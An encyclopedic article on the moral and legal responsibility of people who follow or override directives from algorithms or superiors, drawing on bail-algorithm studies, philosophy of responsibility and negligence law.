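# Accountability and Liability of People Who Override Automated or Institutional Directives

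## What overriding a directive means and what the overseer risks

People who go against instructions from a computer system or a superior can face lawsuits, discipline, lost promotions or public blame if the result is bad, and so can people who obey a wrong instruction. This problem affects nurses who receive dosing alerts, judges who receive risk scores, pilots who fly with an autopilot, caseworkers who apply eligibility rules and civil servants under a minister's orders. It existed before computers, but software now issues many instructions that once came from a supervisor or a rulebook.

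### Overseers, directives and overrides

An *overseer* is a person whose job includes checking a system's output or carrying out an institution's instruction, and who has some power to depart from it. That output or instruction is a *directive*, which may be a recommendation, an alert, a rule built on a score, or an order. An *override* is a decision contrary to a directive, including a refusal to carry it out.

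Overseers need real power to depart from a directive. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. It says oversight cannot be effective where the person has only "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a procedure in which nobody considers what the human does. A clerk who can only read out a system's result is therefore hardly an overseer, and some public offices have moved towards that condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports that computer systems in a number of countries largely settle student loans, social benefits, speeding tickets and tax returns, and that discretion has passed from the officials who meet the public to the managers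 and computer experts who turn policy into decision rules.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets overseers "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The article contains no provision on what happens to an overseer who does so.

A prediction alone is not a directive. Kentucky's bail courts illustrate the difference and show why machine advice and institutional orders belong in one category. Bail is the set of conditions on which an arrested person may leave jail before trial. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a checklist that pretrial officers used to score each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Before June 2011, an officer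 could mention the risk level to the judge over the phone, and the judge could use it as he or she liked. Then a state law, House Bill 463, recommended release without a money payment for every defendant at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same, but the score now came with a recommended decision, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

That directive was both automated and institutional, because a formula sorted the defendants and the legislature chose the cutoff. The cutoff was lenient. About 90 percent of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, whereas judges had previously set no money bail in only 32 percent of cases.

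A judge in this position faces much the same choice as a civil servant who has an order from above. Whoever wrote the instruction had not seen the particular case. The overseer may notice something the instruction did not account for, and if the case goes badly, other people can compare the decision with the instruction. A superior can listen to an objection and then withdraw or repeat the order, but an alert on a screen allows no discussion, so an overseer who doubts it has to find the person in the institution who is responsible for it.

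Overrides are common in some of these jobs. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) examines bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a digest of the study from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, judges overrode the algorithm for 12 percent of the low-risk defendants it recommended releasing and 54 percent of the high-risk defendants it recommended detaining.

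### Five senses of "responsible"

Everyday speech uses one word for several different relations between a person and a bad outcome.

*Causal responsibility* means only that the person's act contributed to the outcome. *Moral responsibility* makes blame or praise appropriate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of it also require that the person had some control over what happened, was able to know what might follow, and was free to act otherwise.

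*Accountability* is the duty to explain one's decision to someone who can impose consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, describes it as a relationship with a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an inspectorate. The person has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences. *Liability* is legal exposure to damages, punishment or loss of a licence. According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people looking for someone liable tend to stop once they find someone to pay, which lets others escape responsibility, while accountability extends to everyone who had a part in the outcome.

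*Career risk* is the chance of dismissal, discipline, a poor evaluation, lost promotion or a damaged reputation. These can happen without a court case and often without a formal finding.

Causal responsibility, moral responsibility, liability and accountability can fall on different people. The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn discusses a programmer who wrote code to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole. A technician set the device to table height without realising that a patient was still underneath, and it crushed the patient. The technician's command and the programmer's code both helped cause the accident. Gotterbarn assigns moral responsibility to the programmer, who should have anticipated such a situation even if no law required it. After such an accident, an ordinary hospital could easily end up paying the damages, while the technician has to explain the event to a review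 board and the manager who bought the machine is never promoted again.

Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explained that US federal rules make pilots legally responsible for a modern aircraft's operation throughout a flight, even though an autopilot and a flight management system control most of what it does in the air.

### Four outcomes

An overseer can follow a directive or override it, and either decision can be right or wrong. "Right" and "wrong" here refer to the outcome, not to how carefully the overseer decided.

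| Decision and outcome | What others can see afterwards | Likely position of the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, and right | A routine case | Little risk and little credit |
| Followed, and wrong | The harm, and the directive that led to it | Some protection from having obeyed, but possible blame for missing the error |
| Overrode, and right | Often nothing, because the harm never occurred | Little credit, and possible discipline for the departure itself |
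| Overrode, and wrong | The harm, and the advice that the overseer rejected | Exposure to every kind of sanction, with the rejected advice as evidence |

The bottom two rows explain much of the overseer's difficulty. Suppose an alert recommends a dose and a nurse withholds it because the patient looks too weak. If the patient is well the next morning, the nurse may have prevented a death, or the dose might have done no harm, and nobody can find out which. If the patient gets worse, the chart shows the recommended dose next to the nurse's decision, so a reviewer can readily conclude that the alert was correct, even though the patient might also have got worse on the recommended dose.

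The direction of the override can reverse this pattern, because mistakes are often hidden when an override adds caution. In Albright's model of bail, a judge who releases a defendant without money bail looks mistaken if the defendant then commits a crime. A judge who demands money is much safer from blame. If the defendant pays, goes free and offends, the demand looks justified, and if the defendant stays in jail, nobody can learn what he or she would have done outside. So when a judge wrongly overrides a recommendation to release, no one can see the error.

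In the model, *cover* is the reduction in a decision maker's blame for a bad outcome because the decision followed a directive. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant offends or misses court after release without money bail, and *c* the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let *q* be the probability that a demand for money keeps the defendant in jail, and *d* the harm to the judge from detaining someone. The judge demands money when *q* × *d* is smaller than *p* × *c*. Cover lowers *c* for anyone who follows a recommendation to release. With invented values of 0.2 for *p*, 10 for *c*, 0.5 for *q* and 3 for *d*, the expected harm to the judge is 1.5 from demanding money and 2 from release, so the judge demands money. If the recommendation cuts *c* from 10 to 6, the expected harm from release falls to 1.2 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's estimate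 of the danger is unchanged.

The economist John Maynard Keynes described the same incentive among investors in *The general theory of employment, interest and money*, writing that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally."

Overriding a directive may also bring worse consequences for the overseer than making the same decision with no directive in place. Albright's evidence for this is anecdotal. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a person who later committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. A school therapist, speaking of an algorithm that flags people as high risk, asked how anyone could "just let them go" after such a warning.

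### Complacency, bias and the moral crumple zone

Overseers also fail to override when they should, and fear of blame is only one reason.

*Automation complacency* means checking a system less when it has usually worked. *Automation bias* means following a system's wrong output, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 passengers aboard after misidentifying it as a military aircraft. Two nearby warships had identified it correctly, but their captains did not dispute the *Vincennes*'s identification because they believed its Aegis system gave its crew information they lacked. Some sources, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, use "automation bias" for too little trust as well as too much. The AI Act uses it only for over-reliance.

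A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) took the image from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She developed the idea from cases such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had overridden an automatic safety system.

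### Three formal acknowledgements

Institutions can put on paper who answers for a decision. Three kinds of document do this, and they can push responsibility in different directions.

A *signed acceptance* is an overseer's signed statement that they take responsibility for a decision. It moves responsibility towards the overseer, or at least makes it harder to argue later that the decision belonged to the software or to management. If the institution asks for a signature only when someone overrides, following the directive becomes less risky for the overseer. A signature does not give the overseer the control or knowledge that moral responsibility requires, so it can formalise a moral crumple zone.

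A *written direction* is a superior's written confirmation of an order to which the subordinate has objected. It moves responsibility to the superior. The subordinate carries out the order and keeps proof of the objection and of who insisted. The superior may reconsider when required to confirm the order in their own name. Because a written direction requires a superior who can respond, it is awkward to use against an automated alert unless the institution has named someone who can confirm or withdraw the alert.

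An *override record* is a log entry that an override took place, usually with reasons. Good reasons, noted at the time, may protect an overseer whose decision ends badly, because they show what he or she knew and considered. But the same entry can also be used as evidence against the overseer, and if the log contains only overrides, reviewers will examine departures from directives but not unthinking acceptance of them. A record is also less useful when the reasons are too brief. In Kentucky, a judge could satisfy the requirement to give reasons by saying a few words to the pretrial officer, such as "flight risk", and a later reviewer would learn very little from them.

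### Kinds of evidence and their limits

Philosophical argument can establish who deserves blame and under what conditions, but not whom employers and courts actually blame. Statutes and judgments set out the formal legal risks, but they don't cover quiet settlements or employees whose contracts simply end.

In laboratory experiments, researchers can decide when a system will be wrong and count how many participants notice, which they would not be allowed to do in a real hospital or cockpit. But participants don't risk losing a licence or pension, so these experiments measure attention and trust better than fear of the consequences. Mock-jury and survey experiments measure blame directly by varying whether a fictional overseer followed the advice, but respondents judge only a short written story, and no one has to pay as a result of their judgments.

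Court and agency records cover many real decisions, including about 131,000 cases in Albright's Kentucky data. Their main weakness is that they often lack the outcome in cases where an override took place. When a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe how that defendant would have behaved if released, and Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to work around this gap. The Kentucky files also do not show what the officer and the judge said to each other in any given case.

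Accident reports reconstruct a single event in great detail, including what the overseer could see and do at each moment. Because they are written after something has gone wrong, they almost never include successful overrides. Case histories of employees who refused an order or departed from a rule are the best source on how an override affects a career, since they can cover the years after the decision. They come mostly from people who sued, went to the press or were vindicated, so they cannot be used to estimate how often people lose their jobs over an override.

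## Philosophical arguments about the overseer's responsibility

Philosophers usually hold that moral responsibility requires control and knowledge, which they call the *control condition* and the *epistemic condition*. In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener observes that the AI systems that perform best tend to be the hardest to control and understand. An overseer who follows or overrides such a system may therefore help cause a harm without deserving blame for it. Philosophers disagree about how much control and knowledge responsibility requires.

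### When an overseer has control and knowledge

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by four conditions that the overseer must meet. The first is *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The second is *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and the action that would reduce it. The third is *self-control*, the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out. The fourth is *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three together amount to moral responsibility.

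If these arguments are right, an institution that deprives its overseers of power, knowledge or attention also loses its grounds for blaming them. But an overseer can meet the conditions for responsibility and still act badly. An official who overrides a university's admissions software to keep out people of colour has all the power, knowledge and self-control that responsibility requires.

These conditions come in degrees. An overseer needs only enough knowledge for the task. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may have a working stop button and clear displays but lack self-control in this sense, because the job is so dull that no ordinary person could keep paying attention. By contrast, Sterz and colleagues attribute self-control to a worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a factory robot would injure a coworker.

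It is less clear how fear of punishment affects an overseer's responsibility. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for no reason. A nurse who expects to lose her job if she overrides an alert has a real but very unattractive option, so she keeps her causal power and, on this account, her responsibility. Other accounts add a separate condition of freedom, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we do not typically hold people responsible for what they did under coercion. Most threats at work fall short of coercion. It seems more accurate to treat the threat of dismissal as a partial excuse for following an alert the nurse thought was wrong. The threat reduces her blame less if she could foresee a death than if she could foresee a headache.

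Expecting to explain their decisions can also affect overseers' intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that it may make overseers more attentive, but that those who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding when they doubt they could explain it well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and job design research, adds that designers may be unable to keep out people with bad intentions, but can encourage good intentions by making the work motivating and satisfying.

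An overseer who followed a wrong directive will often plead ignorance of the error. Emma Rooksby's *How to be a responsible slave* (2009) borrows Ronald Milo's test for such pleas. Ignorance excuses people if they could not have avoided the act, given what they did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance. The second condition is difficult to apply to automation complacency because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks when a system works reliably. A hospital that gives one nurse forty patients because the alerts usually work cannot reasonably expect her to recheck every dose, but it can expect more of a nurse who had time to check and skipped the training on how the alerts fail.

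### Van den Hoven on epistemic enslavement

Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher of technology, argued that some jobs leave their holders unable to meet the epistemic condition. The abstract of his paper in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* describes users who depend on their computers in a way that prevents them from thinking for themselves about what is right and accounting to others for what they did. Rooksby sets out the fuller argument that van den Hoven published in 1998.

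1. A person is *epistemically dependent* on an expert when she has good reason to believe that the expert has good reason for a claim, but cannot assess the claim herself. Most people believe the theory of relativity on this basis.
2. Some workplaces are *epistemic niches*. Nobody can keep track of everything the computers are doing, the computers may contain errors, and users must make some decisions very quickly without outside help. Users therefore cannot question the system as they would question a human expert.
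3. A user who depends on a system in this way, and works in a niche of which it is part, is *epistemically enslaved* to it.
4. An enslaved user does not know the grounds for what she accepts as true, so she can neither decide for herself what to do nor fully justify her actions to others.
5. Deciding for oneself and accounting to others are both parts of moral autonomy. The enslaved user therefore has no moral responsibility for a disaster that results from her use of the system.

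The argument excuses a user who obeys the system. Its premises imply a harsher judgment of a user who overrides it, although Rooksby does not attribute this conclusion to van den Hoven. A dependent user has good reason to trust the system and no means of checking it, so she cannot rationally refuse to defer to it. Suppose a pharmacist who knows only what the screen shows about a patient dismisses a drug interaction warning on a hunch. If the patient dies, she cannot say that she relied on the system, and she has no grounds of her own for dismissing the warning. She may reply that she knew no more than an obedient user would have known, but she took the risk knowing that she could not judge the warning, and even a good outcome would have been luck.

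Users who obey the system therefore have an excuse that users who override it without support do not. This excuse is a moral counterpart to cover, and it seems fair for users who have only the output to go on.

Van den Hoven did not want every computer-related disaster to end with nobody responsible, so he placed a responsibility on users before the emergency starts. From the political philosopher Robert Goodin he took *task responsibility*, an obligation to ensure that something gets done, and *negative task responsibility*, an obligation to ensure that doing it causes no harm. He added a *meta-task responsibility*, an obligation to ensure that conditions allow one to do the task, and to do it harmlessly. An air traffic controller would have to find out, before relying on a new display, whether anyone has checked it and whether controllers have time to question it. If the controller never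 asked, the plea of enslavement is at best a partial excuse. In his abstract, van den Hoven assigns the same kind of duty to IT professionals.

### Rooksby's objections and alternative

Rooksby first objects that epistemic enslavement is too common to remove responsibility. People rely on mechanics, power tool makers and their own glasses without being able to check them. These experts can also make mistakes, and their customers usually lack the skill to question them. The control tower differs only in the pressure to decide at once, which people also face in ordinary life. If van den Hoven were right, people would be responsible for far less than we normally suppose.

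Her second and more substantial objection is that enslaved users keep much of their autonomy. She uses the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between *believing* a claim, which means feeling that it is true, and *accepting* it, which means deciding to reason and act as if it were true. For example, a controller who sees a plane heading for a runway that the system reports as clear may believe her eyes but accept the report, because the system is generally far more reliable than she is. If there is a collision, the controller can argue that it was rational to defer to the system, but she cannot claim that she was compelled to.

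Users can also choose what to do with information that they have no reason to doubt. Rooksby discusses French police officers who shot and killed a driver after a computer wrongly reported that the car was stolen. The computer recommended no course of action. Assuming that the officers had less deadly options, they are answerable for the shooting, even if they are not responsible for the false belief that led to it. This reply is weaker when a system tells its users what to do, and Rooksby concedes that a user who receives an order from an expert system may have no reasonable alternative. Because overseers deal with directives, this concession applies to many decisions about whether to override, but not all, since many directives are recommendations that the overseer can decline.

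She also doubts van den Hoven's remedy. Ordinary employees cannot find most software faults, and even designers cannot guarantee that a complex system is free of them. An employee who hired an expert to look for faults could not judge the expert's work. Junior staff face another difficulty. Information systems also contain data that people enter, so a clerk often cannot tell whether a false figure came from the program or from her manager. If she had to ensure that her information was accurate, she would have to investigate whether her superiors were lying.

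Rooksby's alternative begins with the example of a man who has to feed his dog. He must check that he is free on Saturday to go to the butcher, that he knows which bus to take and, if his plan depends on it, that the butcher will have chopped chicken livers. When a group shares a task, she argues, each member remains responsible for his or her own capacities, but the group has the duty to check equipment and colleagues. The group can assign this duty to supervisors or commission an independent review, and an individual clerk does not have to repeat the checks.

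Rooksby recommends that employers give staff time and training for any supervisory duties they assign. She says employees should use quieter hours to look for oddities in the software and report them, and employers should consider internal ombudsmen and anonymous complaint centres for employees who find that their group has neglected its checks. She admits that her account fits groups of equals best and may leave no obvious person to hold answerable after a disaster. In a hospital or ministry, where a few managers choose the software, it would be natural to start with those managers when deciding who is answerable.

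### Evidence that the system lacks

The first step of Van den Hoven's argument holds only if the user cannot assess the system's claim. A controller who can look out of the window can assess it imperfectly, so the argument does not fully apply to her. Rooksby leaves open when such a controller should trust her own judgement. A short calculation with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on.

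Suppose that a plane occupies the runway on 10 percent of the occasions when the controller asks. The system reports "clear" 99 percent of the time when the runway is clear and 1 percent of the time when it is occupied. The controller sees a plane 90 percent of the time when one is there, and mistakenly thinks she sees one 1 percent of the time when none is. Suppose also that fog or some other common cause does not mislead the system and the controller together. If the system reports "clear" and she has not looked, the odds that the runway is occupied are

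(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1 chance in 900. If she then looks and sees a plane, the odds rise by a factor of 0.90 / 0.01, or 90, and the chance of an occupied runway becomes about 1 in 11.

The system is still probably right, so she can rationally believe its report, but she would be reckless to act on it. A collision could kill hundreds of people and a delay lasts only a few minutes, so a risk of 1 in 11 is far too high. Rooksby's controller defends herself by citing the system's greater reliability, but that justifies only believing the report. The right action also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. When an override adds caution and does little harm, even fairly weak evidence can justify it.

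The evidence must be something the system has not already used. A nurse who overrides a dosing alert because the patient's blood pressure is low counts the same fact twice if the formula behind the alert included blood pressure. If she has noticed that the patient is confused, and the formula does not include confusion, she has independent grounds. Van den Hoven's argument therefore still holds for users who have only the system's output, but it is much weaker for nurses, caseworkers and others who meet the people affected.

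### Raz on legitimate authority

So far the reason to follow a directive has been that a system may know more than its user, but institutions expect obedience even from people who think an order is mistaken. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), explained how this could be justified. In his view, a directive should rest on reasons that already apply to the person who receives it. An authority is normally legitimate over people if following its directives would help them act on those reasons better than judging for themselves would. When these conditions hold, the directive replaces the reasons it was based on, and the person should not weigh them again. Raz compared this to asking an arbitrator to settle a dispute, which is pointless if the two parties go on acting on their own views of the merits.

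Suppose a triage rule is right in 90 of 100 cases and a nurse, judging alone, would be right in 80. If she treats the rule as advice and overrides it whenever she disagrees, she acts on her own judgement every time and gets 80 right. She does better by following the rule even when it looks wrong to her. The exception is an identifiable group of cases that the rule handles badly. If 10 of the 100 patients have a kidney disease that the rule ignores, and for those 10 the rule is right 4 times and she is right 8 times, overriding it for them alone brings the total to 94.

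In an earlier book, *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz illustrated the attitude of obedience with a soldier ordered to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend gives him good reasons to disobey. The soldier admits that the friend may be right, but thinks it is not for him to decide. He also agrees that he should refuse an order to commit an atrocity.

This deference has several limits in Raz's account. An authority may be legitimate on some subjects and not on others, so a hospital's expertise in dosing gives it no authority over how its nurses vote. A directive also replaces only the reasons it was meant to reflect, and an overseer may still act on others. On some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Raz also discussed whether people might disregard directives that are clearly mistaken, and he distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. If exactly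 one figure in a long sum has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total must be wrong, and anyone can see this without redoing the addition. An error of several thousand, however, may show up only when someone goes through every line. An overseer can spot clear mistakes without reopening the whole question, so an exception for them preserves the benefit of deference, while an exception for great mistakes would require checking everything.

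An automated alert also raises the question of whose authority it carries. In "Authority, Law and Morality" (1985), Raz held that a directive can bind people only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of how they should behave. A program has no such view, so any authority its alert has would have to come from the hospital or agency that adopted it. If nobody there has examined the alert or will endorse it, the alert is at most a source of evidence for the overseer.

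Raz's theory is more about what people should do than about whom to blame afterwards. It suggests that an overseer who follows a legitimate directive is justified in doing so even when the directive turns out to be wrong. The overseer still has to answer for judging that the directive was legitimate and covered the case. Courts apply their own rules to people who acted on a superior's orders.

### The problem of many hands

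If the overseer was justified, the fault presumably lies with those who designed, bought or ordered the system, and there are often many of them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the resulting difficulty in "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands" (1980), arguing that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

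The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six cancer patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Its software had errors, the testing was inadequate, the interface was poor, and nobody followed up the accident reports properly. One operator testified that she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, and so failed to notice when the machine was set to give an overdose. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, engineers who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

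Thompson rejected two common answers to the problem. The hierarchical answer places responsibility on whoever stands highest in the chain of command, although that person may have had no control over the decision. The collective answer places it on everyone in the organisation, or only on the organisation as a whole, which hides the difference between those who could have prevented the harm and those who could not. Thompson argued that individuals remain personally responsible if their act or omission was a cause of the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He then examined the excuses officials base on each of these conditions and asked when those excuses succeed.

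On these criteria, the Therac-25 operator was one cause of the overdose, but she has a strong plea of ignorance because she had learned from experience that the machine's messages rarely mattered. Anyone who knew of earlier overdoses and failed to investigate has a much weaker plea. An investigator who starts with the last person to touch the machine will consider the operator before the people with weaker excuses, and may stop with her, making her a moral crumple zone.

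Thompson's approach also applies to a common defence of obedience, that somebody else would have carried out the order anyway. That may be true, but each of ten clerks could say the same of the other nine, and if it excused them all, nobody would be responsible for carrying out the order. The claim is better evidence of how much good a refusal would have done than of whether the clerk who complied took part.

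This approach does not require the shares of responsibility to add up to a fixed total. Sterz and colleagues likewise allow that an overseer and the organisation that deployed the system can both be responsible for the same risk. Kiener goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. If so, neither the overseer nor the manufacturer can escape responsibility by blaming the other.

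### Whether a signature can create responsibility

Institutions sometimes try to settle who is responsible with a signed acceptance of responsibility. Its moral effect depends on whether people can become responsible for something by declaring that they are. David Enoch argues in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012) that they sometimes can. He describes a *normative power*, an ability to change one's own moral position by an act of will. Promising is the best-known example. He adds that people can have a moral duty to use this power.

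The power to take responsibility applies only between two extremes. At one extreme, people are responsible for their own actions whether or not they say so. At the other, Enoch could not become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves by announcing that he takes responsibility for it, because it is too far from anything he did. He calls the area in between *penumbral agency*, and it may include the acts of one's country, the behaviour of one's young children and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own acts. Someone who refuses to accept any responsibility for such things seems to be doing something wrong, even though they were not responsible to begin with.

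An overseer's signature can fall anywhere on this scale. A doctor who overrides an alert is already responsible for that decision, and signing only acknowledges this. If she had good reasons and the patient dies anyway, the death is a consequence of her act that she did not control, and she may be able to take responsibility for it, perhaps by meeting the family and explaining what she did. She is much further removed from a hidden fault in software that she did not choose and could not inspect. The manager who bought the software is closer to that fault, so if anyone has a duty to take responsibility for it, the manager is a better candidate.

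In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) imagine military robots so independent that nobody could fairly be blamed for what they do. They suggest that a high-ranking person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for everything the robots do, in return for the prestige of the post. Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge that blaming someone with no causal link to the harm resembles scapegoating, but argue that informed consent can make it fair.

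Many overseers do not meet that condition. A promise extracted by a threat does not normally bind, and an employee who must sign an acceptance form to keep her job is making something close to such a promise. She may also know too little about the software to understand what she is accepting, and she receives none of the officer's prestige in return. If she has no real power to depart from the output, someone else has assigned her the blame, and her signature merely records that.

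Even a free and informed signature can't easily make the officer blameworthy, because blaming people means finding fault with what they did. If he deployed the robots carelessly, it is fair to blame him whether or not he signed. If he took every reasonable precaution, having signed doesn't make his conduct careless.

Signing for a system can create obligations even for someone who is not at fault. Goetze (2021), in *Moral entanglement*, distinguishes three ways of taking responsibility for events that another agent or process caused: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. Such a signatory can take on a duty to explain what happened, help the people harmed and try to prevent a recurrence. *Responsibility beyond Control* similarly argues that people can take forward-looking responsibility for things still beyond their control, and considers whether someone can take on too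 much. A nurse who signs for a system that she cannot inspect, alter or switch off may have taken on too much, since she would owe explanations that only the manufacturer could give.

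## Legal rules on who is liable

Courts can award compensation without deciding who deserves moral blame. They apply narrower tests, so a nurse whom most philosophers would excuse can lose a lawsuit, and a judge who made a careless decision may be immune from being sued. Most claims against overseers are for *negligence*, which means causing harm through a lack of reasonable care. The rules differ between countries and, in the United States, between states.

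### Negligence in four steps

A person who sues for negligence has to prove four things, normally by showing that each is more likely than not.

1. *Duty.* The defendant had a legal duty to take care for the claimant's safety or interests. Doctors, nurses and pilots plainly owe this duty to patients and passengers. Claims against officials who run benefit schemes more often fail at this step.
2. *Breach.* The defendant fell below the *standard of care*, the level of care that a reasonably competent person in the same job would have shown.
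3. *Causation.* The claimant would probably have escaped the harm if the defendant had taken proper care.
4. *Harm.* The claimant suffered a kind of injury or loss that the law compensates. An override that breaks every protocol but hurts nobody gives no one a negligence claim.

Medical cases often depend on whether the doctor breached the duty of care. Since *Bolam* (1957), English courts have found a doctor not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, although under *Bolitho* (1997) a judge can reject a professional opinion that has no logical basis. Many US states similarly protect doctors who follow a "respectable minority" of their profession. Following custom gives less protection in other occupations. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast,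 even though tugs did not yet generally carry radios.

The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later proposed a formula for breach. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of harm without it, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose that rechecking a dosing alert takes two dollars' worth of a nurse's time and prevents a $100,000 injury once in every 10,000 checks. Each check prevents an average of ten dollars in harm, so leaving it out is careless under the formula. If the nurse has too many patients to do the check, the formula points to carelessness by the hospital that set the staffing levels.

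A claim can fail even when the breach is obvious if the claimant cannot prove that the breach caused the harm. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, hospital staff gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and he became almost blind. The House of Lords ordered a retrial in 1988 because excess oxygen was one of several possible causes, and the trial judge had not properly found that it was the actual cause.

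The same difficulty affects many overrides. Suppose that 50 of every 100 patients bleed on the dose a doctor chose, and 30 of every 100 would have bled on the dose an alert recommended. If the recommended dose would have prevented some bleeds and caused none, the override harmed 20 of the 50 injured patients. The probability that it caused any one patient's bleed is 40 percent, so the claim fails. If the recommended dose would have cut the bleeds to 20, the probability is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent, and the claim can succeed. Some US states soften this rule by compensating patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.

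### One prescription and four combinations

Suppose a drug's standard dose is 5 mg and a doctor uses software that recommends a dose for each patient. The software may recommend the standard 5 mg or a nonstandard 10 mg, and the doctor may follow or reject the recommendation. In every row below, the patient suffers an injury that the other dose would have avoided.

| Software recommends | Doctor's response | Dose given | Likely position under US malpractice law |
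|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg (standard) | Follows | 5 mg | Usually not liable, because the care was standard |
| 5 mg (standard) | Rejects | 10 mg | Probably liable, with the rejected advice as further evidence |
| 10 mg (nonstandard) | Follows | 10 mg | Probably liable, although courts have not tested how far the advice helps |
| 10 mg (nonstandard) | Rejects | 5 mg | Usually not liable, even though the software was right, but this could change |

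Liability depends largely on the dose given. A doctor who gives 5 mg is fairly safe whatever the software recommended, and one who gives 10 mg is at risk. Following customary practice is therefore a doctor's main legal protection, and the safest use of the software is to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. This wastes the software's most valuable advice, the advice that improves on standard practice.

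The last two rows are uncertain because, as of mid-2024, US courts had not directly decided how advice from AI changes the standard of care. If competent doctors come to rely on a program, following its nonstandard advice may become acceptable practice, which would protect the doctor in the third row. The doctor in the fourth row would probably not lose protection at the same time, because the respectable-minority rule protects the use of older methods for a while. Survey experiments suggest that lay people are already more lenient toward the third doctor than legal doctrine is, but judges decide many cases without a jury, and most others settle.

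Courts will also have to decide what counts as careful use of the software. No competent doctor would give a hundredfold overdose because the software recommended it, but what a doctor should do is less clear when the advice is plausible and nobody can inspect the reasoning behind it. A court might expect the doctor to know whether a regulator had cleared the software and whether anyone had tested it on similar patients, or it might expect the hospital to find this out.

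Doctors seem to accept that the risk is theirs. When the law professor Sara Gerke and her team held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, the surgeons generally regarded themselves as ultimately responsible even when they used AI (Medical Economics, 2025). The group was small, and its answers are better evidence of what surgeons expect than of what courts will do. Those expectations still matter because perceived liability influences whether doctors and hospitals use the tools at all, as *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) points out.

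The risk of prosecution may push doctors in the opposite direction from the risk of a malpractice suit. Many US states require doctors to consult a drug-monitoring program before they prescribe opioids, and some of these programs supply a risk score called NarxCare. Its maker insists that the score does not replace a doctor's judgement. Yet a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). If the program wrongly flags a cancer patient as someone collecting prescriptions from several doctors, the patient may go without pain relief, because the doctor has much more to fear from prescribing than from refusing.

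### When the employer pays

An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability* or *respondeat superior*. It usually makes a hospital liable for the negligence of a nurse it employs. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, so a patient who wants the hospital to pay for such a doctor's mistake may have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own staff.

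An employer can be liable even when an employee breaks an instruction. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival, although his employer had expressly forbidden drivers to obstruct other buses. The company still had to pay because he was doing his job, though badly. The same reasoning would ordinarily cover a nurse who overrides an alert while treating a patient, but not someone who uses the override for their own purposes, such as stealing drugs.

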